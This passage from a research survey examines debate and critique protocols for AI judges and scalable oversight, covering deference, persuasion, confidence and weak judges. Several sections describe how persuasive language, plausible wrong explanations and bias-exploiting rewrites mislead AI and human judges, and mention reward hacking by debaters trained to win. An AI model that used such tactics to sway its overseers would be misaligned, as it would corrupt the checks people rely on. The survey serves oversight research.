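Another remedy is to hide which agent wrote each answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that agents in ordinary debates often defer to an answer because it comes from another agent. In the paper's model, an agent gives each answer some initial weight and adds more when it reads that answer in the debate. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on another agent's. If it adds 1 to its own and 4 to the other, the totals are 4 and 6, so it will probably switch. If it adds 1 to each, the totals are 4 and 3, so it will probably keep its answer.

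Removing the labels that identify an agent's own answer should make the added weights equal. Choi and colleagues measured how often agents switched to another's answer when they disagreed, minus how often they kept their own. For Qwen 2.5 32B on a general-knowledge exam, removing the labels reduced this difference from 0.608 to 0.024. That nearly eliminates the deference, but it doesn't improve accuracy if both agents share a misconception. In Ji's panel, anonymity changed accuracy by no more than one or two points.

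Okawa's formula predicts that a more varied group is less likely to lock into a bias. In simple choices without a right answer, mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek weakened the consensus. For judging, Okawa mixed sampling temperatures rather than models. Self-preference fell from 0.895 to 0.876, and agreement with people rose from 86.9% to 87.8%, but both changes are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Together with the poor results of Song and colleagues' mixed pairs, these results give little reason to expect that variety alone will fix a biased debate.

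Rewriting the roles has had mixed results. In Song and colleagues' experiment, giving both judges neutral instructions removed most of the added error, but on average two judges were still no better than one. Ji used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for the skeptic, the advocate and the expert. The best of seven versions raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% on one set of 120 examples, and by 5 points on another 120. The first gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of versions tried. In the first set, all seven extra correct answers were cases where the panel had previously abstained, and 49 examples were wrong with every version.

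A system could also hold fewer debates. Ji trained a small model to predict, from the first verdicts and the agents' confidence, when further debate would do harm. On the Wikipedia claims, debating only 5% of the examples raised the score from 2.0 points below the single judge to 0.6 points above it. In a trial on 50 examples per dataset, the models had to process 24–45% less text with no detectable loss of accuracy, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss.

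The largest gains come from changing how a judge sees the arguments. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, used groups of three small open models on 220 competition mathematics problems. At least one of the group's answers was correct 83.6% of the time, but a majority vote picked a correct answer only 72.2% of the time. When the models disagree, the method has three steps:

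1. It keeps one argument for each distinct answer and rewrites all of them in the same plain style. Each model then picks an answer.
2. If the picks differ, each model chooses again, this time with one argument for its own pick and, where possible, two for the strongest rival.
3. The system prefers an answer that at least one model kept under this pressure and that most models chose in the second round. If there is no such answer, it falls back on counting the picks.

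The first step removes the advantage of a popular answer or a familiar style. The second deliberately restores pressure from the majority to see which picks models abandon. Models abandoned 59.8% of their wrong picks but only 19.1% of their right ones, so a pick they keep is more likely to be correct.

Lee and colleagues also added an exact copy of the rival argument, which gave the models no new information. The models abandoned 18.9% of their correct answers, compared with 11.7% when they just answered the same question again. Repetition alone can therefore turn a model against a correct answer. This could also happen in a debate when two agents with the same training make the same argument.

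The full method was 3.2 to 6.2 points more accurate than the best comparable alternative in each group of models. It recovered 53.6% of the correct answers that majority voting missed and kept 98.4% of those that voting found. It also improved the final answers when Lee and colleagues applied it to completed debates.

The method would be harder to use for scoring essays or summaries. Two solutions to a mathematics problem either give the same answer or they don't, but scores of 3 and 4 for coherence may reflect nearly the same opinion. The rewriting step would have to be limited to the judges' arguments, because rewriting the texts themselves in plain prose would remove some of the differences in fluency that the judges are supposed to score.

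## What critique and rebuttal add when the right answer is known

Many of the studies described so far compare a judge with human raters, whose scores aren't always right. If a debate lowers a summary's score from 4 to 3 and the raters gave it a 4, the judge may have become too harsh or may have noticed a fault that the raters missed. Tasks with known answers remove that doubt. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, so researchers can count the wrong answers a judge accepts and the right answers it rejects, and see which of these errors a critique or rebuttal changes.

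Tasks with known answers address a narrower question, because a verdict of right or wrong doesn't show whether debate makes a judge less harsh on a scale from 1 to 5 or less biased toward markdown. An answer key can also contain mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes an automated review that found problems in 646 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, the test required nine entries, so it failed programs that included both end dates and produced ten.

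### Earlier experiments with weaker judges

Two studies from 2024 used a design that later work followed. Stronger models debate, a weaker judge decides, and the researchers compare the result with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues to the judge with no opponent. In the standard version of consultancy, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read each story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge hadn't read the story, but software showed it which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

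| Accuracy | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Much of the gain probably came from the quotations. AI judges did better when the debaters could only quote the story than when they could both quote and argue, and worse when they could only argue. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate only partly made up for not being able to read it.

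An AI judge that scores a summary or a program usually sees everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested nine tasks, six of which hid nothing from the judge. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the consultant was wrong half of the time, so the judge answering alone is a better baseline. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini Pro 1.5, the only judge as strong as the debaters. It also tended to produce more position bias than the other protocols.

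Kenton and colleagues found a clearer advantage for debate when a model chose which answer to defend. Weak judges were much more likely to notice a wrong choice in a debate than in consultancy, though they were also slightly less likely to believe a correct one.

### A critic that may agree

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format closer to evaluator-defender debate. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic running on the same model says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The two then exchange speeches for two rounds, with the proposer acting as defender. A weaker judge from the same model family then decides whether the solution is correct.

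To separate the effects of these steps, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge four kinds of material: the solution alone (the single judge), the solution with the proposer's defence (consultancy), the solution with the critic's opening statement, and the full debate.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, 120 logic puzzles and about 740 competition mathematics problems. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which a model has to work out a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of coloured cells.

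The main measure is macro-F1. For one class of solutions, such as the correct ones, F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for incorrect ones. If 60% of solutions are correct and a judge marks every solution correct, its accuracy is 60%. But its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

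| Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code: Qwen 3.5 122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen 3.5 35B, Qwen 3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
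| Maths: Qwen 3.5 122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths: gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths: Qwen 3.5 35B, Qwen 3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues find a gain from debate over consultancy in five of the eight rows. Compared with the solution alone, debate is well ahead in three of those rows (both logic pairs and the larger Qwen pair on code) and modestly ahead in a fourth (the same Qwen pair on maths). In the fifth, gpt-oss on maths, consultancy's one-sided defence made the judge worse, and debate only brought it back to about where it would have been with no arguments.

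### Wrong answers accepted

Debate improved on consultancy mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions. By the error counts in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell from about 49% to 22% with Gemini, from 70% to 47% with Opus, and from 61% to 33% with the larger Qwen pair on code. The judges rejected few correct solutions under either protocol.

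When it saw only the solution, Opus 4.5 was a harsh judge. It rejected correct solutions in 21.0% of all cases and passed wrong ones in 16.0%. With debate, false rejections fell to 0.8% and false passes rose slightly, to 18.5%. The Qwen judge was lenient on its own, passing wrong solutions in 17.0% of cases and rejecting correct ones in 4.7%. Debate roughly halved its false passes. So the same protocol corrected both a harsh judge and a lenient one, probably because the critic could agree with the proposer. A critic instructed to object, like CourtEval's, would not have defended the correct solutions that Opus 4.5 was rejecting.

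### What the critic and the judge need

The pairs that gained on code and logic differed from the two that didn't in two ways. First, their critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. With gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, so its critiques didn't help the judge.

The second is that the judge checked what the critic said. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done its own verification. Among correct verdicts, the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen judges did so 78–100% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. No human checked these labels, but the drop is too large for modest labelling errors to explain.

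In one failed case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1. The critic pointed to that input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge wrongly stated in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, and passed the solution with 99% confidence. In a successful case, a program had to build a tree whose branches added up to a requested total. The critic argued that the program accepted totals that were too small for any tree. The Qwen judge worked through a three-node example that neither debater had mentioned, found that the numbers didn't add up, and rejected the solution.

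A judge can also be too capable to benefit from debate. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model used for the debaters cut debate's lead over consultancy on code from 0.140 to 0.033. The debate score barely changed (0.833 to 0.837), while the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Simplifying the smaller judge's prompt also reduced the lead, to 0.073. With both changes, the lead was 0.019 and no longer statistically significant. Debate therefore seems useful within a fairly narrow range, where the judge can follow an objection but wouldn't have thought of it. It is hard to say which condition matters more, because there are so few pairs and both conditions fail in the same two.

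### Following the critic when it is wrong

On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466, worse than chance, when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss the figures were 0.903 and 0.564, and for the smaller Qwen pair 0.775 and 0.522. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway, so the gap overstates the critic's influence. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it.

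That seems to conflict with the high verification rates, but those rates cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct, so they don't show what the judge did when the critic misled it.

With Gemini, the critic's own verdict was right 90.9% of the time, and the judge's verdict after reading the full debate was right 91.7% of the time. The corresponding figures were 78.1% and 80.7% with Opus, and 89.4% and 87.9% with the larger Qwen pair on code. The weaker judge added little, so a team that trusts its critic could use the critic's verdict directly. The case for a separate judge is stronger when the critic might be trying to win, which it had no reason to do in these experiments.

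### What rebuttals added

The last two columns of the macro-F1 table compare scores with and without rebuttals. With Gemini on logic, the score was 0.906 with them and 0.896 without. Rebuttals raised the score in four of the eight rows and lowered it in the other four, with an average change of about −0.005. For the three pairs that clearly gained from debate on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94–99% of problems. Excluding the original solution, rebuttals raised the cost per puzzle from $0.13 to $0.49 with Gemini and from $0.76 to $1.55 with Opus.

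This is a poor result for the defender, but these critics gave it few unsound objections to rebut. The larger Qwen critic objected to about 5% of correct programs. It more often made the mistake of agreeing with a wrong program, which left the proposer with no criticism to answer.

The smaller Qwen critic objected to about 16% of correct programs, so the defender had more mistaken objections to answer. With rebuttals, the judge's wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all solutions, but its wrongful acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The total error rate stayed at about 22.5%. The exchange made the judge more lenient without making it more accurate, much as the defence lawyer did in Jeong and Lee's court cases. Both sides speak in the rebuttal rounds, so the defence may not be solely responsible for the change.

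Other experiments also mostly suggest that the first exchange matters most. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after that. Keramati and colleagues also found that a second round made essay scoring worse, and they suspect that longer debates drift and accumulate contradictions.

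*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found more benefit from longer exchanges. It tested a judging system built on Qwen 3 14B that decides whether a model's response to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety rules) is harmful. Agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa, rose from 0.571 without debate to 0.696 after one round, 0.714 after two and 0.733 after three, then fell to 0.722 by the fifth. The first round produced about three quarters of the gain reached by the third.

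Rebuttals may also help more once models have been trained to write them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, adding a reply from the first debater brought accuracy almost up to the level that the normal judge achieved without that reply. Elasky and colleagues measured only the verdicts of systems without debate training and make no claim about training.

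### Objections to the format and the measure

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections to the post. The first was that the format isn't adversarial debate, because the critic may agree. The commenter called it a "scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary judge with extra steps, and argued that the important test for supervising AI systems has debaters trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues accept the description. They chose the format for a fair comparison with consultancy, since both let the proposer defend a solution it produced itself. They plan to train models with this format and with strict win-or-lose debate. The objection limits what the results show about dishonest debaters, but it matters less if the goal is only to get more accurate scores from cooperative models.

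The second objection was that macro-F1 might favour debate. The measure rewards a judge for using both verdicts, and judges in consultancy tend to pass nearly every solution. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. The judge that passes half of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and the one that passes 90% has about 0.40, although neither is more accurate than the other.

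Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge passed 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with those pass rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 0.011. The actual difference was 0.141. Elasky and colleagues also reported the change in accuracy and in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions passed and the share of wrong solutions failed. A judge that guesses at random has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever its pass rate.

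| Debate minus consultancy, in points | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Logic: Opus | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Code: larger Qwen pair | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Code: gpt-oss | +1.3 (not significant) | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Code: smaller Qwen pair | +0.6 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Maths: larger Qwen pair | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Maths: gpt-oss | +5.0 | +5.8 |
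| Maths: smaller Qwen pair | +1.5 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |

The same five pairs gain on every measure, so the finding holds despite the objection, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. For the larger Qwen pair on maths, macro-F1 rises by 15.5 points and accuracy by 2.5.

Another commenter pointed out that the critic and the judge always came from the same model family and might share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought this was likely and said they would test it.

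### An earlier study with the opposite result

Four months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results from a related study. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen 3 8B debated with Qwen 3 4B as the judge, on programming tasks and an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Debate was worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equal in four and better in one. Showing the judge only the solutions worked at least as well as either protocol.

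The worst results came from programming debates in which two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own solution and the judge could pass both, one or neither. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% with consultancy and 90% with debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were correct 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako attributed this to the judge seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that at least one must be right.

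The later paper offers a different explanation, that many of the solutions marked wrong were right. If a faulty test rejects a valid program and a debate persuades the judge to accept it, the judge's correct verdict counts as a false positive. GPT-5-mini's two solutions both passed the tests in 82% of cases, so faulty tests could easily account for many of the remaining failures. Repeating the experiment on corrected tasks would show how many. Faulty tests can't explain why debate also failed to beat the plain solutions on the ARC puzzles, where the answer is an exact grid. Weak judges might be the reason, since Qwen 3 4B also gained nothing from debate in the later study.

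On the ARC puzzles with a single GPT-5-mini proposer, generating four versions of each speech and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. This result hints at the effect training could have.

### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

Known answers also let researchers test whether debate can correct a judge's prior beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well cloth masks block the virus, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant. The correct answers came from fact-checks against scientific papers.

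| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points for the sceptics, and the sceptics' difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). The 15.2-point lead mostly reflects the harm consultants did. When mainstream participants started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it.

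The study is a limited test of whether debate corrects bias. The sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general views had little effect on their answers to these particular claims, and debate had little bias to remove. The study is stronger evidence that debate helps people with different views judge individual facts.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges personas that copied the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. After debates tailored to these personas, the judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

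Carro and colleagues ran a harder test on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. They chose pairs of statements so that a mistaken general belief would lead to a wrong specific answer. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a question about American policy towards them. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no significant effect. Even after debate, people did only modestly better than chance.

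Debate had less consistent effects on AI judges. When their instructions contained the mistaken belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The planted beliefs are an imperfect stand-in for bias. A model told to hold a belief may keep defending it because it is following instructions, and debate might work better or worse against a preference learned in training.

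## When persuasion overrides accuracy

In Elasky and colleagues' programming tests, the larger Qwen judge did worse than chance when its critic was wrong. A wrong argument can mislead a judge because its truth is harder to assess than its presentation. A debater can sound certain, give many details, write at length or have the last word without being right. Among people, detail is at least a rough sign of knowledge because inventing it takes effort, but a language model can produce it as easily for a false claim as for a true one.

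### Checking a claim or summarising it

Suppose an answer states that a train leaving at 22:40 and arriving at 01:15 takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The critic says it takes 3 hours 35 minutes and explains at length how people miscount across midnight. The defender replies only that the answer is right. A judge that verifies the claim counts 1 hour 20 minutes before midnight and 1 hour 15 minutes after it, and passes the answer. If the judge summarises the debate instead, it correctly notes that only the critic gave a detailed explanation, but wrongly fails the answer on that basis.

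A judge's written reasons may not show whether it verified a claim or followed the more forceful side, because they can sound careful in either case. A better test is to give the judge similar arguments for true and false claims. It will accept many more of the true ones if it verifies them, but will accept both at about the same rate if it follows the more forceful side.

Feng and colleagues suggest three reasons why group discussion made AI judgments less robust in their tests of ChatEval. An agent with a commanding tone may persuade the others, an early argument may frame the rest of the discussion, and repetition may make the useful points harder to find. They support these explanations with individual cases but don't measure how much each contributes.

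### A challenge in conversation or two answers side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the same counterargument affects a model differently depending on how the model receives it. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and explained their reasoning. For each model, Kim and Khashabi collected questions that another model had answered differently, and used the other model's reasoning as the counterargument. The original answer was correct in about half of these disputes, and the counterargument's answer was correct in the rest.

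In the follow-up version, the model received the counterargument as the user's next message and then chose a final answer. In the side-by-side version, it received the question and both answers in one prompt and chose which answer was more accurate.

| | Right answer abandoned: follow-up | Right answer abandoned: side by side | Wrong answer corrected: follow-up | Wrong answer corrected: side by side |
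|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
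| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

On average, the models abandoned 45% of their right answers in conversation and 31% side by side. The three Llama models account for most of the difference, while GPT-4o mini abandoned more right answers side by side than in conversation. The gap for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini is about five points, which could be chance with roughly 200 right answers each.

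The side-by-side version also corrected fewer wrong answers, so the better choice depends on how often the first answer is right. Let q be the share of disputed answers that were right at first, a the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected. The change in accuracy is then (1 − q)c − qa. When half the disputed answers were right at first, accuracy rises by 10.6 points in conversation and 12.3 side by side. If 80% were right and the models switched at the same rates, accuracy would fall by 22.9 points in conversation and 13.7 side by side. Challenging a judge that is usually right can therefore lower its accuracy, though by less in the side-by-side version.

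Longer reasoning made the counterarguments more persuasive whether or not they were right. In conversation, the models abandoned 16.4% of right answers when they saw only the rival answer, 34.3% when they saw about half of the reasoning, and 45.2% when they saw all of it. But a blunt one-line correction with no reasons made them abandon 75.7%. The models may have taken it as the user telling them the answer rather than as an argument to assess.

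The quality of the reasoning did have some influence on whether models switched. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the reasoning on both sides of 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. When a model switched, the counterargument scored 0.9 points higher on average than the model's own reasoning. When it didn't, its own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher on average. The two groups overlap heavily, though, with standard deviations of 6 to 7 points.

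These results suggest that a defender's reply shouldn't reach the judge as the next message in a conversation about the judge's own score. CourtEval comes close to this, because its judge gives a score and then receives objections to it. A safer design would give a fresh copy of the judge the question, answer, critique and defence in one prompt, present both arguments as the work of third parties, and ask for a score from scratch. Kim and Khashabi similarly advise people who want to correct a model to start a new session and frame the task as an evaluation. Applying their work to debate is an extrapolation, since their experiment had one challenger and no defender.

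### Is a confident argument a better one?

A model's confidence can mean its tone or the probability it assigned to each word as it wrote. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied word probabilities in debates about essay scores in *The Confident Liar*. GPT-4o mini played both a supporter, which argued for a score range, and a critic, which challenged the supporter's reading of the essay. GPT-5 mini then rated how well each argument followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence. It also flagged severe failures, such as invented evidence.

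Confidence and rated quality had an average correlation of 0.335 for the supporter and 0.177 for the critic. These figures are probably too high, because each averages the strongest correlations found among many ways of summarising the probabilities. Even if they are accurate, confidence accounts for only about 11% of the variation in quality ranks for the supporter and about 3% for the critic.

Confidence was more useful for finding severe failures. Given one failed argument and one sound one, the best confidence measure would pick out the failed one 80% of the time for the supporter and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing. A system might use low confidence to decide which defences to check. It shouldn't weight the two sides by confidence, because the supporter's words were consistently more probable than the critic's through most of the argument, so weighting would favour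 the defence regardless of the essay's quality. The published results cover only essay scoring with one pair of models, and don't show whether confident arguments persuaded the final judge or made its scores less accurate.

### Persuasive language

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to wrong maths solutions without changing the maths. Fourteen AI judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. Persuasive language raised scores by up to 8%, for example from 3.88 to 4.19 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. With GPT-4o, the largest rise was 4.2%, but its average score rose in only 14 of 42 tests and mostly fell in the others, so it may sometimes have penalised the persuasive language.

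The scores without any persuasion look like a bigger problem. Four of the judges scored the wrong solutions between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5 on average. Partial credit is reasonable for a solution with one error, but an average above 4 suggests that the judge often missed it.

A defender can mislead a judge without using manipulative language. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. Ordinary plausible explanations, the kind an honest defender of a wrong answer would write, shifted the models' judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did.

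Current models also write in a way that AI judges rate highly. In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), five strong AI judges rated debate speeches, and all five scored GPT-4.1's speeches above those of expert human debaters. People didn't rate the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the result may partly reflect the judges' bias toward machine writing. Training could make the problem worse if a critic rewarded for winning learns to argue more forcefully instead of more accurately.

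In a debate, the opponent is supposed to expose persuasive but inaccurate arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 people on AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Rewriting one side's speeches to exploit common biases moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. However, the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original version and couldn't point out the manipulation. They also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The result shows that a factual reply doesn't cancel the effect of persuasive style, but the study didn't test whether an opponent that noticed the style could cancel it.

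### How often discussion changes an answer

Persuasion is useful when it corrects a mistake, so it matters whether each change is toward the right answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found that models often change what they say about each other's arguments without changing their own answers. Groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. With friendly instructions, 71–96% of replies reported strong agreement with the other model's argument, compared with 10–19% with hostile instructions. But the models ended with their original option in 92–97% of cases. Even when Qian secretly told one model to oppose the other's central claim, the other model changed its option only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% without that instruction.

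The study uses opinion questions, so its results can't show how often right answers became wrong. Its models also changed their answers far less than Kim and Khashabi's did, probably in part because they often agreed from the start, while Kim and Khashabi selected only cases of disagreement.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counted changes in both directions. Three copies of a model answered each multiple-choice question, discussed it for three rounds and decided by majority. The first three rows of the table come from these experiments, and the last comes from *HCP-MAD* (2026), which used ordinary debate as a baseline for a new method.

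| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, 6,525 debates on MMLU-Pro | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| GLM-4.6, 200 questions from MMLU-Pro | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss 20B at low reasoning effort, 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary debate on MMLU, an easier exam | 14.9% | 6.1% |

Debate raised accuracy by 8.5 points in one experiment and lowered it by 8.7 in another. With GLM-4.6, debate corrected five wrong answers but lost six right ones, so accuracy fell by only half a point. How readily a model revises its answers doesn't predict well whether debate will raise or lower accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but the Llama group lost 8.5% of its correct majority answers and the Sonnet group lost 2.2%.

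The models in these experiments were deciding on their own answers, but AI judges have similar trouble when they debate a verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) found that when three copies of Qwen3 4B initially disagreed, the others persuaded a correct judge to abandon its verdict in 35–40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the discussion ended immediately whenever all three agreed.

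### Instructions, quotations and length limits

Telling a judge to resist persuasion is the easiest countermeasure, but it works poorly. In a test with one model, Hwang and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore persuasive language helped against only some kinds of it. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive language carried over into the reasoning. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) promised debating models a reward for each correct answer. This didn't significantly reduce switches from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases there were more such switches.

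Liu and colleagues propose a checklist that makes judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. In their study, people who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Those people may simply have been more careful, and the checklist is untested in AI debates.

The evidence is better for quotations that software can check against a source, which helped AI judges more than arguments did in the debates about science-fiction stories. Khan and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger debater than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, fabricated fewer quotations than either. The check confirms only that the words appear in the source, so a debater can still quote out of context or draw the wrong conclusion. Checking also requires a source text. A critic and defender debating a summary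 could quote the original article, but the evidence so far comes from judges that couldn't read the story.

Evidence for length limits is weaker. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one model explain a true answer neutrally while another argued forcefully for a false one. They tested limits from 30 to 300 words for both sides. Five small open models, each judging its own debates, made the fewest confident errors at around 90 to 120 words. Above that, results varied by model, and the best length may well differ for stronger judges. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models given plain instructions were better at ranking short arguments than long ones. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference.

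A length limit can also remove useful reasoning. When Kim and Khashabi cut about half of each counterargument, the models abandoned fewer right answers (34.3% instead of 45.2%) but also corrected fewer wrong ones (51.9% instead of 66.4%). The cuts were random, though, whereas a debater writing to a limit could keep its best points. A direct test would vary only the limit in an evaluator-defender debate and count both the right answers abandoned and the wrong ones left uncorrected.

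### Hidden identities and swapped speaking order

Hiding who wrote an argument nearly eliminated deference to other agents in Choi and colleagues' experiment, but barely changed accuracy in Ji's panel. Evaluator-defender debate can't be fully anonymous, because a list of faults obviously comes from the critic. A system can still hide which model wrote each argument and which side supports the judge's earlier score. Hiding which side supports the score might matter more, given how differently models treat a challenge to their own answer, but it needs to be tested separately.

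Speaking order may also affect accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But every debate about a given story used the same order, and there were only four stories, so the true side may have spoken first in the two easier ones.

Swapping the order of a debate is harder than swapping two answers, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the argument it responds to. The system has to hold a second debate in which the other side opens, which roughly doubles the computation. It can then average the two scores or look more closely at answers whose scores differ.

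Showing a judge each pair of solutions in both orders and averaging the results would address only the effect of order. When Hwang and colleagues did this, persuasive language still raised one side's share of wins from 36% to as much as 42%. Most of the additional wins came from verdicts that had been ties. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 kept favouring the side that supported the motion even after the researchers removed the effects of position and labels.

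### A judgment recorded before the debate

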